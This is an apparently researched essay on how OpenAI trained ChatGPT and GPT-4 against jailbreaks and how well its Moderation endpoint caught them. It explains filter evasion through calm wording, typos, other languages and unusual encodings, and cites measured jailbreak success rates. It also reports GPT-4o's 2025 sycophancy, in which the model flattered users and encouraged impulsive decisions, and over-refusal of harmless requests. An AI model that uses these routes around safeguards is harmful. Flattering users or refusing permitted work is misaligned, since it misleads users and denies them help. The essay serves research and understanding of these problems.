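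The numbers are invented, and a real chatbot chooses among an enormous number of possible replies. The fix also has to work for more than bedtime stories, so staff would add versions of the request as a letter, a poem or an interview. If they overdid this, the chatbot might start refusing to discuss the novel at all. For GPT-4, OpenAI addressed this risk by having its models rewrite forbidden prompts into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, then checking that GPT-4 did not refuse them. In the example, such a prompt might ask for a bedtime story about the detective's childhood.

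Agarwal's remark does not make clear whether OpenAI added the jailbreaks of early 2023 to its training data as rankings like this one, as example answers for the chatbot to imitate, or as both. For GPT-4, OpenAI used both labelers' rankings and artificial examples of refusals in the style it wanted.

### Replies that users flagged as not factual

Feedback on factual errors is the only user feedback that can be traced in the record to a named part of OpenAI's training process. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 report, the company collected ChatGPT data that users had flagged as not factual, then gathered additional comparisons from labelers and used these to train its reward models.

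OpenAI used the flags to fix what it calls open-domain hallucinations, which are false statements about the world in general. For closed-domain hallucinations, in which a model misreports a text it has been given, OpenAI used GPT-4 instead of user flags. GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed any hallucinations in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the result, repeating the process up to five times if errors remained. The original and corrected answers then became a comparison pair for the reward model.

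After both kinds of work, accuracy on measures such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was around 60%, compared with 30% for an earlier version. OpenAI did not say how much of the improvement came from users' flags. It also tested GPT-4 against three earlier versions of ChatGPT on its own factuality questions and wrote that the GPT-3.5 models had been improving with each iteration. That is consistent with the release notes of 9 and 30 January, in which OpenAI promised better factuality.

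In this process, users flagged conversations for review, and labelers decided what the model should have said. So if a user wrongly flagged a true statement, labelers would have spent time reviewing it, but the model would not necessarily have learned anything false.

### Which way the thumbs-down button pushes

Users and OpenAI both want false answers corrected, but they want different things with jailbreaks, because a user whose jailbreak works has received what they asked for.

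| What ChatGPT did | Reason for the user to press thumbs-down | Change OpenAI would want |
|---|---|---|
| Stated something false | Yes, if the user notices | Yes |
| Refused a harmless request | Yes | Yes |
| Refused a harmful request | Yes | No |
| Answered a jailbreak | No | Yes |

If that is right, raw ratings would push the model towards refusing less, since users complain about refusals of every kind but almost never about successful jailbreaks. A thumbs-down also doesn't distinguish a correct refusal from a mistaken one. Data on jailbreaks would then have to come from somewhere else. This is an inference from users' incentives, not something OpenAI has reported about ChatGPT. There are exceptions, such as contest entrants and well-meaning testers, who may have reported their own successes.

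The second half of the inference, that jailbreak data came from elsewhere, is well supported. OpenAI and its staff described getting jailbreaks from social media, private messages, chatbots used as attackers, red-teamers, and labelers whose job was to break the model, but never from ratings. For GPT-4, OpenAI also added a reward that did not depend on what users liked. A GPT-4 classifier used a written rubric to sort each reply, for example as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe answer. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for answering those known to be safe. It weighted this signal to overcome what it called undesired preferences of the ordinary reward model. So even rankings from paid labelers had not been enough to produce the refusals OpenAI wanted.

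There is less evidence that user feedback became training data than that known jailbreaks did. OpenAI made ChatGPT less likely to refuse in the 15 December update, after two weeks of public feedback. This is consistent with training on user ratings, but staff could also have made the change after reading complaints, without training on ratings. Rozado found that the 9 January version refused some quiz questions that the previous version had answered, so other factors could outweigh any pressure towards fewer refusals.

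Much later, on 3 March 2026, OpenAI similarly announced in its *Model Release Notes* that GPT-5.3 Instant, then a current ChatGPT model, would produce fewer unnecessary "dead ends" (presumably including refusals) and caveats, and that the change directly reflected user feedback. When OpenAI credits users for a change in how cautious its model is, the model tends to become less cautious, though two announcements more than three years apart are a small sample.

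Whether training on user ratings would lead to fewer refusals also depends on how OpenAI used them. If a thumbs-down only sent a conversation to a labeler, as the factual flags did, the labeler could still rank a correct refusal first, which would remove most of the bias. If a thumbs-down directly lowered the reply's reward, the model would learn the bias. Testing this would require comparing how often users press thumbs-down after refusals and after successful jailbreaks, and only OpenAI has those records.

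### What happened when thumbs data became a reward

In April 2025 OpenAI used ratings more directly, in an update to its GPT-4o model. The update, which finished rolling out on 25 April, made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI considered this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

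The problem got past most of OpenAI's checks. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and decided to go ahead because the users had responded well. User approval had helped cause the problem, and it also made the problem harder to detect.

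The episode supports the idea that rewarding what users like makes a model more compliant. It is weaker evidence about refusals, because agreeing with someone's bad idea differs from answering a forbidden question, and OpenAI had safety tests, focused on malicious users, that could block a release. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that jailbreaks became easier in those few days. The episode is relevant to jailbreaks more indirectly, in that it shows how training on user ratings affects a model's behavior wherever nobody is testing for those effects.

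It is also uncertain whether the ChatGPT of 2022–23 was trained in this way. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs data as one of the signals the company used to teach its models, as though this were routine. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI wrote that the April update had introduced the thumbs-based reward. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had long used ratings to choose or check training examples and only began rewarding the model for them directly in 2025. In that case, the early ChatGPT updates used ratings only to choose or check examples, and the bias towards fewer refusals would have been weaker than the incentives suggest. But the fuller account could also mean that OpenAI added one more thumbs-based signal to existing ones.

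In that account, OpenAI also said it had not announced the April 2025 update prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it conceded that its release notes had not contained enough information about the changes. The one-line notes of early 2023 may have left out as much, so they are poor evidence of what a version was or wasn't trained on.

### Limits on what OpenAI could train on

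Two policy changes in spring 2023 reduced the data available for training. On 1 March, the day it opened ChatGPT's model to developers, OpenAI announced that it would no longer train on data customers sent through the API unless they opted in. On 25 April, it let ChatGPT users turn off their chat history and promised not to train on conversations held while history was off.

The developer policy came late in the period and did not apply to the chatbot, where most DAN use took place. It did affect attacks that used the system message, an instruction developers can set to tell the model how to behave before the conversation starts. The only jailbreak technique that OpenAI illustrated in its GPT-4 report relied on hostile system messages, and OpenAI planned to learn from the attacks of this kind that it detected. Under the new policy, OpenAI could still monitor developers' traffic for abuse,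 but to train on an attack, it would have needed either the customer's permission or its own testers to recreate the attack.

The setting that let users turn off chat history arrived six weeks after GPT-4, so it did not affect the updates up to March. Its effect on later updates is hard to estimate. Most people who turned off their history presumably did so for privacy, but the setting also let someone use an unpublished jailbreak without adding it to the training data. With history off, OpenAI still kept conversations for 30 days and could review them for abuse.

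## What the Moderation endpoint did

Training changed which answers ChatGPT was likely to write, while the Moderation endpoint scored text that a user or ChatGPT had already written. The endpoint was a separate filter that OpenAI ran alongside the chatbot, at an address where other programs could send it requests. It could flag an answer that a jailbreak had produced, but it did not make ChatGPT more likely to refuse.

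OpenAI had run a simpler filter on GPT-3. According to *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022), it classified each output as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and OpenAI's documentation warned of false alarms. In one case it marked a positive statement as unsafe because the text contained the word "lesbian". The newer filter had more categories and much more training data. In August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's staff described how they built it in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

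### From a text to a flag

The filter is a small GPT language model, but OpenAI replaced its last layer, so it cannot write anything. It gives a text one score between 0 and 1 for each category, which represents its confidence that the text belongs there. The filter flags the text if any score passes the threshold for its category. The program that sent the text, such as the ChatGPT website, can then warn the user, hide the text or do nothing.

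The thresholds differ a great deal between categories. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) estimated them for a version from late 2023 by finding the highest score that passed and the lowest that didn't among 269,578 results. Text was flagged at a score of about 0.62 for violence and 0.53 for sexual content, but only about 0.01 for self-harm instructions.

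Setting a threshold is hard mainly because harmful text is rare. In a random sample of the traffic OpenAI received in 2022, about 0.17% of texts were hateful, or 170 in every 100,000. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (both rates are invented). The filter then raises 136 correct flags and about 998 false ones, and the share of flags that are correct is

136 / (136 + 998) ≈ 12%

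A higher threshold would remove many of the false flags, but it would also miss more of the hateful texts.

### What OpenAI trained it to detect

Markov and colleagues defined five main categories and three severe subcategories. They initially left harassment out of the public endpoint because it still needed work, so developers got seven categories. Their rules for labelers allowed neutral mentions of a group, hate speech quoted in order to comment on it, sex education, and neutral descriptions of violence. The filter had more trouble with fiction. The rules counted "I will kill you" as violence, although the line could be unremarkable in a novel.

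Harmful texts of any category are rare in production traffic, so labelling random samples would mostly have produced harmless examples. OpenAI instead used active learning, in which the current model helps to choose the next texts for people to label. Staff drew a large random batch of production traffic, masked personal information and scored the texts with the latest version of the filter. They then picked some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least sure. Once labelled, these texts went into the training data for the next version.

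To test the method, Markov and colleagues ran three rounds with it and three with purely random selection. In each round they scored 500,000 production texts and chose about 2,000 for labelling.

| Category | Share of randomly chosen texts | Share of texts chosen by active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
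| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% |
| Hate with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% |

About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning fell into at least one category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Filters trained on the texts chosen by active learning also improved more in every category.

This is a patch-and-retrain loop like the chatbot's, and in principle it could have picked up jailbreaks once ChatGPT's traffic arrived. But two of its three ways of choosing texts depend on the filter already scoring them as possibly harmful. An answer that explains a scam calmly and politely would score close to zero in every category, so only the random selection could find it, and a labeler applying these categories would then have marked it as safe. The loop made the filter better at recognising the kinds of text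 that OpenAI had already decided to look for.

### The workers who labelled the text

Some of the labels came from workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an outsourcing firm. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, many of them graphic descriptions of abuse and violence. Perrigo (2023) reported this in TIME on 18 January 2023, in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, after reviewing internal documents and interviewing four of the workers. OpenAI confirmed to him that the work had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it eventually built into ChatGPT.

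The contracts were worth about $200,000 and covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen workers formed a team for each subject. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home about $1.32 to $2. Three of them said they were expected to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70 and said workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour. All four workers described lasting distress. They said counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful, which Sama disputed. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, and delivered its last labels in March.

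Markov and colleagues wrote that their labelers had been vetted by counsellors, had access to mental health support and could opt out. They did not name the labelers' employers, and TIME could not establish whether OpenAI used firms other than Sama, so the paper and TIME may have described different workers. OpenAI told Perrigo it had understood that Sama's workers could decline tasks without penalty.

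The labelling also affected what the filter could learn. Markov and colleagues warned that vague instructions make labellers rely on their own judgement, and that the resulting inconsistent labels confuse the model. They held regular sessions to settle difficult cases. The documents Perrigo reviewed included a Sama worker's question about a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, but no reply from OpenAI. One unanswered question is weak evidence about the labels as a whole. The subjects of the three teams are more informative, because none of them covered fraud, malware or other kinds of harmful advice.

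### What ChatGPT users saw

OpenAI had said at launch that it would use the filter "to warn or block" unsafe content. The most careful description of how this looked comes from the second half of 2023, when Mahomed and colleagues experimented with the website. ChatGPT checked the user's prompt and its own reply separately, and each could end up in one of three states:

- With no violation, nothing happened.
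- With a warning, the text stayed visible but turned orange, above or below a notice.
- With a more serious violation, the notice was red and the text disappeared.

The notice read that the content "may violate our content policy" and invited users to report an error, adding that "your input will aid our research in this area". Flagging a prompt did not stop ChatGPT from answering it. ChatGPT wrote out each reply in full before the filter's result appeared, so a quick reader could see at least part of a reply that the site then hid.

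The interface may have been more lenient at first. A LessWrong commenter discussing the launch noted that ChatGPT would mark a question in red as illegitimate, answer it anyway and offer a button for reporting mistakes. The commenter concluded that OpenAI had prioritized gathering training data over preventing bad answers.

The notice told users that their reports would help research. The orange warnings probably went to texts with middling scores. If so, the reports also gave OpenAI users' opinions on the cases where the filter needed more labels.

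But OpenAI could have collected answers without showing them. Its servers recorded the conversation either way, and users could have reported a wrongly hidden answer as easily as a wrongly coloured one. If OpenAI had blocked answers, some users would have given up, and it would have lost the rest of their conversations. Blocking would also have hidden many harmless answers, because a filter for rare content is often wrong when it flags something. A warning is therefore a sensible default even for a company with no interest in the data. The commenter's account of the interface fits both a wish to collect data and a wish to avoid hiding harmless answers, and OpenAI probably had both motives.

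Whatever the motive, an orange notice above a forbidden answer was unlikely to deter a user who had worked to get that answer through a jailbreak.

### Why many jailbreaks passed

The filter's main limitation was that it scored a text's surface features. Hate speech and graphic violence tend to use recognisable words, but much harmful advice doesn't. A polite email asking an employee to confirm their bank details may be an attempt at fraud, yet it contains nothing hateful, violent or sexual. A jailbreak that produced such an email only had to get past ChatGPT's refusals, because the filter would not flag it.

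Context was another problem. *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced a later filter, explains that most moderation data came from social network posts and dealt mainly with hate speech. Chatbot text differs in style and length, and its possible harms are more varied. A harmless-looking reply such as "Yes, that would work" may also be dangerous because of the prompt it answers.

In their own tests, Markov and colleagues had also found that the filter was not good at handling typos or deliberately altered spellings. Only about 5% of its training texts were in a language other than English. They had not rigorously evaluated it on other languages because nearly all of OpenAI's traffic was in English. They recommended using the filter together with other measures.

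### How much it reduced the success of jailbreaks

The best measurement comes from *Do Anything Now*, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), who collected jailbreaks that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They used prompts from eleven major groups of related jailbreaks to ask ChatGPT forbidden questions in thirteen areas restricted by OpenAI's usage policy, and counted the share it answered as the success rate. They then sent the answers to the Moderation endpoint and measured how far the success rate fell when flagged answers were excluded.

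The endpoint cut the average success rate across all the jailbreaks by 0.091, from 0.685 to 0.594. For the most effective prompt, it cut the rate by 0.431, from 0.994 to 0.563.

| Area of the question | Average success rate | Cut by the endpoint | Best prompt's success rate | Cut by the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.603 | 0.192 | 0.987 | 0.400 |
| Hate speech | 0.587 | 0.148 | 1.000 | 0.467 |
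| Health consultation | 0.616 | 0.120 | 0.973 | 0.833 |
| Pornography | 0.838 | 0.114 | 1.000 | 0.340 |
| Legal opinion | 0.779 | 0.088 | 1.000 | 0.707 |
| Government decisions | 0.706 | 0.086 | 0.993 | 0.353 |
| Financial advice | 0.746 | 0.085 | 0.987 | 0.660 |
| Political lobbying | 0.896 | 0.074 | 1.000 | 0.507 |
| Economic harm | 0.750 | 0.068 | 1.000 | 0.380 |
| Privacy violations | 0.600 | 0.056 | 1.000 | 0.267 |
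| Illegal activity | 0.517 | 0.052 | 0.993 | 0.300 |
| Fraud | 0.632 | 0.049 | 0.987 | 0.193 |
| Malware | 0.640 | 0.049 | 1.000 | 0.193 |
| Average | 0.685 | 0.091 | 0.994 | 0.431 |

The average cut means the endpoint flagged about 13% of the successful answers (0.091 / 0.685). It did best on physical harm and hate speech, where it had matching categories, and worst on fraud and malware, where it had none. It also had a category for sexual content, but flagged only about 14% of the successful answers on pornography. ChatGPT answered 77% of the pornography questions without any jailbreak, so many of them were probably mild.

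For the best prompt, the largest cuts were for health, legal and financial questions, although the endpoint had no category for advice on any of these. The filter was most likely reacting to the tone the jailbreak imposed on the answers. Some jailbreaks in the study told ChatGPT to swear or be abusive in every sentence, and one answer to a question about joint pain was full of profanity and suggested cutting off an arm. This explanation remains a guess, because Shen and colleagues do not give the wording of their best prompt's flagged answers. If it is right, a calmer version of the same jailbreak would have got the same advice past the filter more often.

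Shen and colleagues blamed the endpoint's design as a classifier, which can only recognise what its training data contained. Their example was an answer that encouraged the user to write racist abuse but contained no explicit hate speech. The other two filters they tested did worse. A moderation model from the company Together cut the average success rate by 0.030, and Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails cut it by 0.019.

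These numbers don't transfer directly to ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23. The answers seem to have come from the March 2023 model, since the success rates match those of the 0301 snapshot, but the endpoint was newer. Its eleven categories included harassment and two more specific kinds of self-harm, which the launch version lacked, so the launch version probably caught less. Counting every flagged answer as a failed jailbreak also overstates the filter's effect, because ChatGPT often left such answers on the screen. However, ChatGPT checked the user's prompt as well as the reply, while Shen and colleagues used the endpoint only on replies. Checking prompts would have added some warnings, though a flagged prompt still got an answer.

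ChatGPT answered 41% of the questions asked without a jailbreak, and the endpoint cut this by only 0.2 percentage points.

### What it flagged by mistake

The endpoint passed most jailbreak answers but flagged many ordinary television scripts. Mahomed and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from summaries of first-season episodes of 100 popular American series. The endpoint flagged 18.6% of the GPT-3.5 scripts and 17.2% of the GPT-4 ones. It also flagged 69% of the 81 real scripts they could find, including half of those rated suitable for all but younger children. Violence was the main reason, and superhero series were among the most often flagged.

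Length partly explains the gap between real and generated scripts. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while the prompt used for the generated ones had produced an average of 576 in a trial, and a longer text has more chances to contain a scene that the filter flags. Length also complicates any comparison with Shen and colleagues' results. Even so, a typical crime drama contains more of the vocabulary the filter targeted than a polite explanation of how to commit fraud. The endpoint also gave slightly different results for the same text on repeated runs, so Mahomed and colleagues ran each generated script through it twenty times.

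If OpenAI had lowered the thresholds to catch more jailbreaks, it would have flagged even more fiction. A false flag on ChatGPT's reply differs from over-refusal because ChatGPT had already done what the user asked.

Other critics focused on how the filter treated different groups of people. The only such test from the period is in *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute that tested the system as it stood in January 2023. Rozado found that the filter flagged negative comments about some groups as hateful but passed identical comments about others. According to the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, the most protected groups included disabled, gay, transgender, Asian, black and Muslim people. Christians and Mormons ranked far lower, and wealthy people, Republicans and university graduates came last.

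The definition of hate explains part of this ranking. Markov and colleagues limited the category to identity-based attacks on "specific chosen groups", and few definitions of hate speech would cover attacks on graduates or the wealthy. But religion is normally a protected characteristic, so the definition doesn't explain why Muslims were better protected than Christians.

One possible cause is a step OpenAI took to reduce bias. An early version of the filter had rated the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence, apparently because its training data mentioned such groups mostly in hateful sentences. OpenAI therefore generated sentences from templates, such as one calling someone or something selfish. It labeled a sentence hateful if the template was filled with a group of people, and safe if it was filled with an object such as a blanket. After OpenAI added 69,000 of these artificial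 examples, the filter's score on hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, on a 0-to-1 measure of how well it catches hateful text without false alarms.

The templates trained the filter not to treat an insult or a group's name as hateful on its own. If OpenAI filled in some groups much more often than others, the filter may also have learned to protect those groups more. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2022), published three weeks after ChatGPT's release, quoted this passage while arguing that definitions of hate had often served to censor opinion. The passage describes an attempt to stop the filter from treating mentions of minorities as hateful, so it is poor evidence of a plan to censor, though uneven protection could still have been a side effect. Markov and colleagues wrote that bias remained and that the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score.

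That second kind of bias harms the people the filter was supposed to protect. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) tested five moderation services and found that they wrongly flagged speech about identity groups more often than other speech. Content about disability tended to trigger categories such as self-harm, and the services were more likely to flag content about non-Christian groups as violent or hateful. Danaë Metaxa, who worked on the television study, told Penn Engineering that the groups most exposed to hate speech are also the ones over-moderation hurts.

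All such systems seem to be somewhat uneven. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes, of the University of Pennsylvania, compared OpenAI's endpoint with six other systems on 1.3 million statements about some 125 groups (The Independent). The systems often disagreed about identical statements, and the disagreements were larger for some groups than for others (Annenberg School for Communication, *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*).

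### What came after it

OpenAI has replaced the model behind the endpoint several times. Mahomed and colleagues tested a version called text-moderation-006 in late 2023. The title of OpenAI's guide, as cited in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), refers to harmful content in both images and text. OpenAI has also released a separate safeguard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, which *CoPE* (2025) cites alongside the endpoint's documentation.

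Other companies built filters specifically for chatbots. Meta's Llama Guard, from December 2023, is a language model fine-tuned to classify both prompts and replies, which addresses the problem of answers that are harmful only in context. OpenAI had moved in a similar direction with GPT-4, using a classifier during training to reward the right kind of refusal. The classifier's judgements could therefore affect what the model wrote.

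The endpoint was still in use in 2026, and people were still debating its false alarms. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on real therapy sessions, along with Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, to see how much of the conversation between patients and therapists the filters would flag as undesirable. People in therapy have good reasons to talk about self-harm, violence and abuse, but a filter that scores only the wording can hardly tell those reasons from bad ones.

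## The case that each update made ChatGPT harder to jailbreak

The Moderation endpoint let most jailbreak answers through, so if OpenAI was making ChatGPT harder to jailbreak, it was doing so mainly through training. OpenAI claimed that repeated rounds of release, feedback and retraining would make jailbreaking harder over time, and its main evidence was GPT-4. In the statements on record, nobody at the company claimed that every update had this effect.

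### Releasing first and fixing afterwards

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. The company described it briefly when it launched ChatGPT and more fully in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay about preparing for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Combined with what staff said in interviews, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers cannot foresee every way in which a model will fail.
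2. When many people use the model, they run into failures that the developers missed.
3. Early models can do less harm than later ones, so failures cost least if they happen early.
4. What developers learn from fixing one model carries over to the next.
5. So developers should release models while they are still imperfect and improve them through use.

Leike defended the first step when he told Heaven that it is "very difficult to really anticipate what the real safety problems are going to be" before release. As an example, Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and he thought OpenAI could have lessened the problem by collecting its training data differently. Jailbreaks fit this step less well, since Leike and Agarwal both said they had known jailbreaking was possible. But they could not have listed the particular prompts users would write, which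 adversarial training needs.

The second step depends on how many people attack the model. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to do so. OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, that these experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its recruitment probably favoured risks already on the minds of academics and AI firms. The public has different blind spots. Alex Albert, a computer science student who ran a website collecting jailbreaks, argued that a thousand enthusiasts would find more exploits than ten experts in a lab, according to Freethink's *How ChatGPT “jailbreakers” are turning off the AI’s safety switch*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, seemed to agree, writing on Twitter, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models."

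Exploits that the public finds help only if OpenAI hears about them and acts. Albert told Freethink that he and Vaibhav Kumar had sent their jailbreaks to OpenAI first and published them only after weeks without a response. Kumar gave Tech Monitor a matching account, but the two worked together, so their accounts are not independent.

The argument depends heavily on its third step. OpenAI wanted society to work out what it wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low" and to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". Agarwal told Heaven that the stakes were already a lot higher than six months earlier, but still lower than they might be a year later. If a jailbreak in 2023 mostly produced offensive text or information available elsewhere, then it revealed, with little harm, a weakness that might matter a great deal in a more capable model. OpenAI also wrote that it would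 significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

A company can release a model early without releasing it to everybody at once. In 2019 OpenAI first published only a smaller version of GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, because it worried about misuse. It later called this "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment (The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*). If he is right, OpenAI could have opened ChatGPT to the public in stages, and every step of the argument would still hold. It would have learned more slowly, but fewer people would have copied each jailbreak while it worked on a fix.

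The fourth step matters most for jailbreaks, because without it the updates would not build on one another. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) said that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, its model for writing code, had informed ChatGPT's safeguards, and that it would apply lessons from ChatGPT to more capable systems.

### What staff predicted

Leike made the most specific prediction. In March 2023, he told Heaven that OpenAI was "very optimistic" that targeted adversarial training could improve the situation a lot. "It's not clear whether these problems will go away entirely," he said, but the company thought it could make "a lot of the jailbreaking a lot more difficult".

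This is a fairly modest prediction. It concerns the difficulty of much, but not all, of the jailbreaking, so a few new jailbreaks that work would not refute it. Leike gave no date and no measure of difficulty. His prediction would come true if familiar kinds of jailbreak became much harder to use, and it would be wrong if most jailbreaks stayed about as easy as before. He also put a lot of weight on watching how people used the system and reacting, though he added that OpenAI should still deal in advance with any problems it foresaw.

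Fedus made a more general point that wasn't specific to jailbreaks. He thought a process in which "we deploy, get feedback, and refine" could produce the most aligned and capable technology, and he expected new issues to keep emerging as the technology changed. Brockman's tweet was more a statement of what OpenAI needed than a forecast. He expected the stakes to rise a lot and thought it would be critical to have models that could withstand "great adversarial pressure".

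Leike was right not to promise that the problem would disappear. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak against its GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models, from $25,000 to $50,000. To earn it, a researcher has to find a jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI may have raised the reward because such jailbreaks had become harder to find, but it also had more to lose from them by then.

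OpenAI's paid red-teaming is also less democratic than Brockman's phrase suggests. The company's general reward programme excludes jailbreaks, according to OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, and researchers have to apply to join private campaigns on particular harms.

### GPT-4 as the product of the loop

OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months aligning GPT-4, using lessons from its adversarial testing programme "as well as ChatGPT". The dates limit how much ChatGPT could have contributed. GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting experts to attack it that month. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the public had been using ChatGPT for only 104 days, about half of the period. OpenAI ran its internal adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March, so it had almost no time to train on jailbreaks from the weeks just before.

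OpenAI made some fixes without the public's help. One expert asked an early version of GPT-4 how to make a dangerous chemical at home, and the model gave the steps. OpenAI collected more training data on such requests, and the launch version refused the same prompt.

Ordinary RLHF had left two problems. According to the OpenAI system card, models were "still quite brittle" after it, particularly where the instructions to labelers had been too vague, and the early GPT-4 also refused harmless requests. OpenAI's main new tool for both problems was the classifier with the written rubric, which it called a rule-based reward model. It works in five steps:

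1. The GPT-4 model in training writes a reply to a prompt that OpenAI has already sorted as harmful or safe.
2. A separate GPT-4 classifier receives the reply, a rubric written by people and, optionally, the prompt. The classifier is "zero-shot", which means it works from the instructions alone, without example answers.
3. The classifier goes through the rubric and picks the option that fits the reply. In an example OpenAI printed, it first settles whether the reply is a refusal, whether it gives reasons and whether it contains harmful content, then chooses among 18 options, the first of which is a bare apology.
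4. OpenAI converts the chosen option into a reward. If the prompt was harmful, a refusal in the desired style earns the reward. If it was safe, a proper answer does.
5. OpenAI combines this reward with the score from the ordinary reward model, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The detective-novel example shows why the fifth step needs care. The ordinary reward model had given the bedtime story that revealed the ending a score of 2, and the refusal a score of 1. Suppose the classifier adds w points to a correct refusal and takes w points from a forbidden answer. The scores become

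story: 2 − w  refusal: 1 + w

When w is 0.25, the story still scores higher than the refusal, 1.75 to 1.25. They tie when w is 0.5. When w is 1.5, the refusal scores higher, 2.5 to 0.5, the same scores as in the earlier example, where the reward model was trained on new rankings from labelers. For a harmless request, such as a story about the detective's childhood, the signs are reversed and a refusal loses points. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI did compute weights for this purpose, and it rewrote some of the reward model's training data where the two signals conflicted.

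Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model produces, so if the model almost never refuses a certain kind of prompt, there are hardly any refusals to reward. OpenAI therefore put its artificial refusals into the earlier imitation stage, so that the model would refuse often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

This design has an advantage against jailbreaks because a jailbreak usually disguises the request, while the classifier evaluates the reply. A forbidden answer is still forbidden when a fictional character gives it, so the classifier can penalise the answer even when the prompt looks innocent, provided that OpenAI has put the prompt in the harmful group. But the classifier only affects training. After release, the model has to recognise new disguises without the classifier, and whether it can depends on how well it generalises from the disguises it has seen.

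### What the 82% figure measures

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content "on our internal evaluations", as its product page put it. According to the system card, staff built such tests from categories in OpenAI's content policy, such as hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. They gave the model a set of prompts, which OpenAI called challenging, aimed at eliciting each kind of content. Classifiers and people then judged whether the replies contained that content.

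The figure is a relative reduction, so GPT-4 would answer about 7 out of 100 disallowed requests if GPT-3.5 answered 40, and about 1 if GPT-3.5 answered 5. OpenAI did not state the underlying rates in the text.

GPT-4 also handled sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, in line with OpenAI's policies 29% more often than GPT-3.5. When OpenAI tested the models on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

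So there is good reason to think that GPT-4 refused plain harmful requests much more reliably. A model must do this to resist jailbreaks, because nobody needs a jailbreak to get an answer that the model gives anyway, but it isn't enough. OpenAI's published example of improved refusals is an undisguised question about building a bomb. Some of the test prompts may have been disguised, but OpenAI published no separate success rate for jailbreaks. It wrote only that it had used data from earlier models to reduce the range of jailbreaks that worked. By the time of GPT-4.5, OpenAI was reporting tests of disallowed requests and tests of jailbreaks separately.

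It is also unclear which GPT-3.5 OpenAI meant, because its chart of the results includes two, the older text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. The choice could matter a lot. In a different test in the same document, labelers preferred GPT-4's replies to "GPT-3.5" replies on 70.2% of prompts, and to "GPT-3.5 Turbo" replies on 61.1%. If OpenAI measured the 82% against the older model, some of the improvement had already reached ChatGPT's users before GPT-4.

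The tests were not independent of the training either. OpenAI designed them partly to compare versions of the model during development and aimed them at areas where it was also working on fixes, so the results measure progress on problems it had already identified. OpenAI also did most of this work in English and had not thoroughly tested it in other languages. In a later revision of the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 sometimes allowed a request in an unusual encoding that it refused in plain English.

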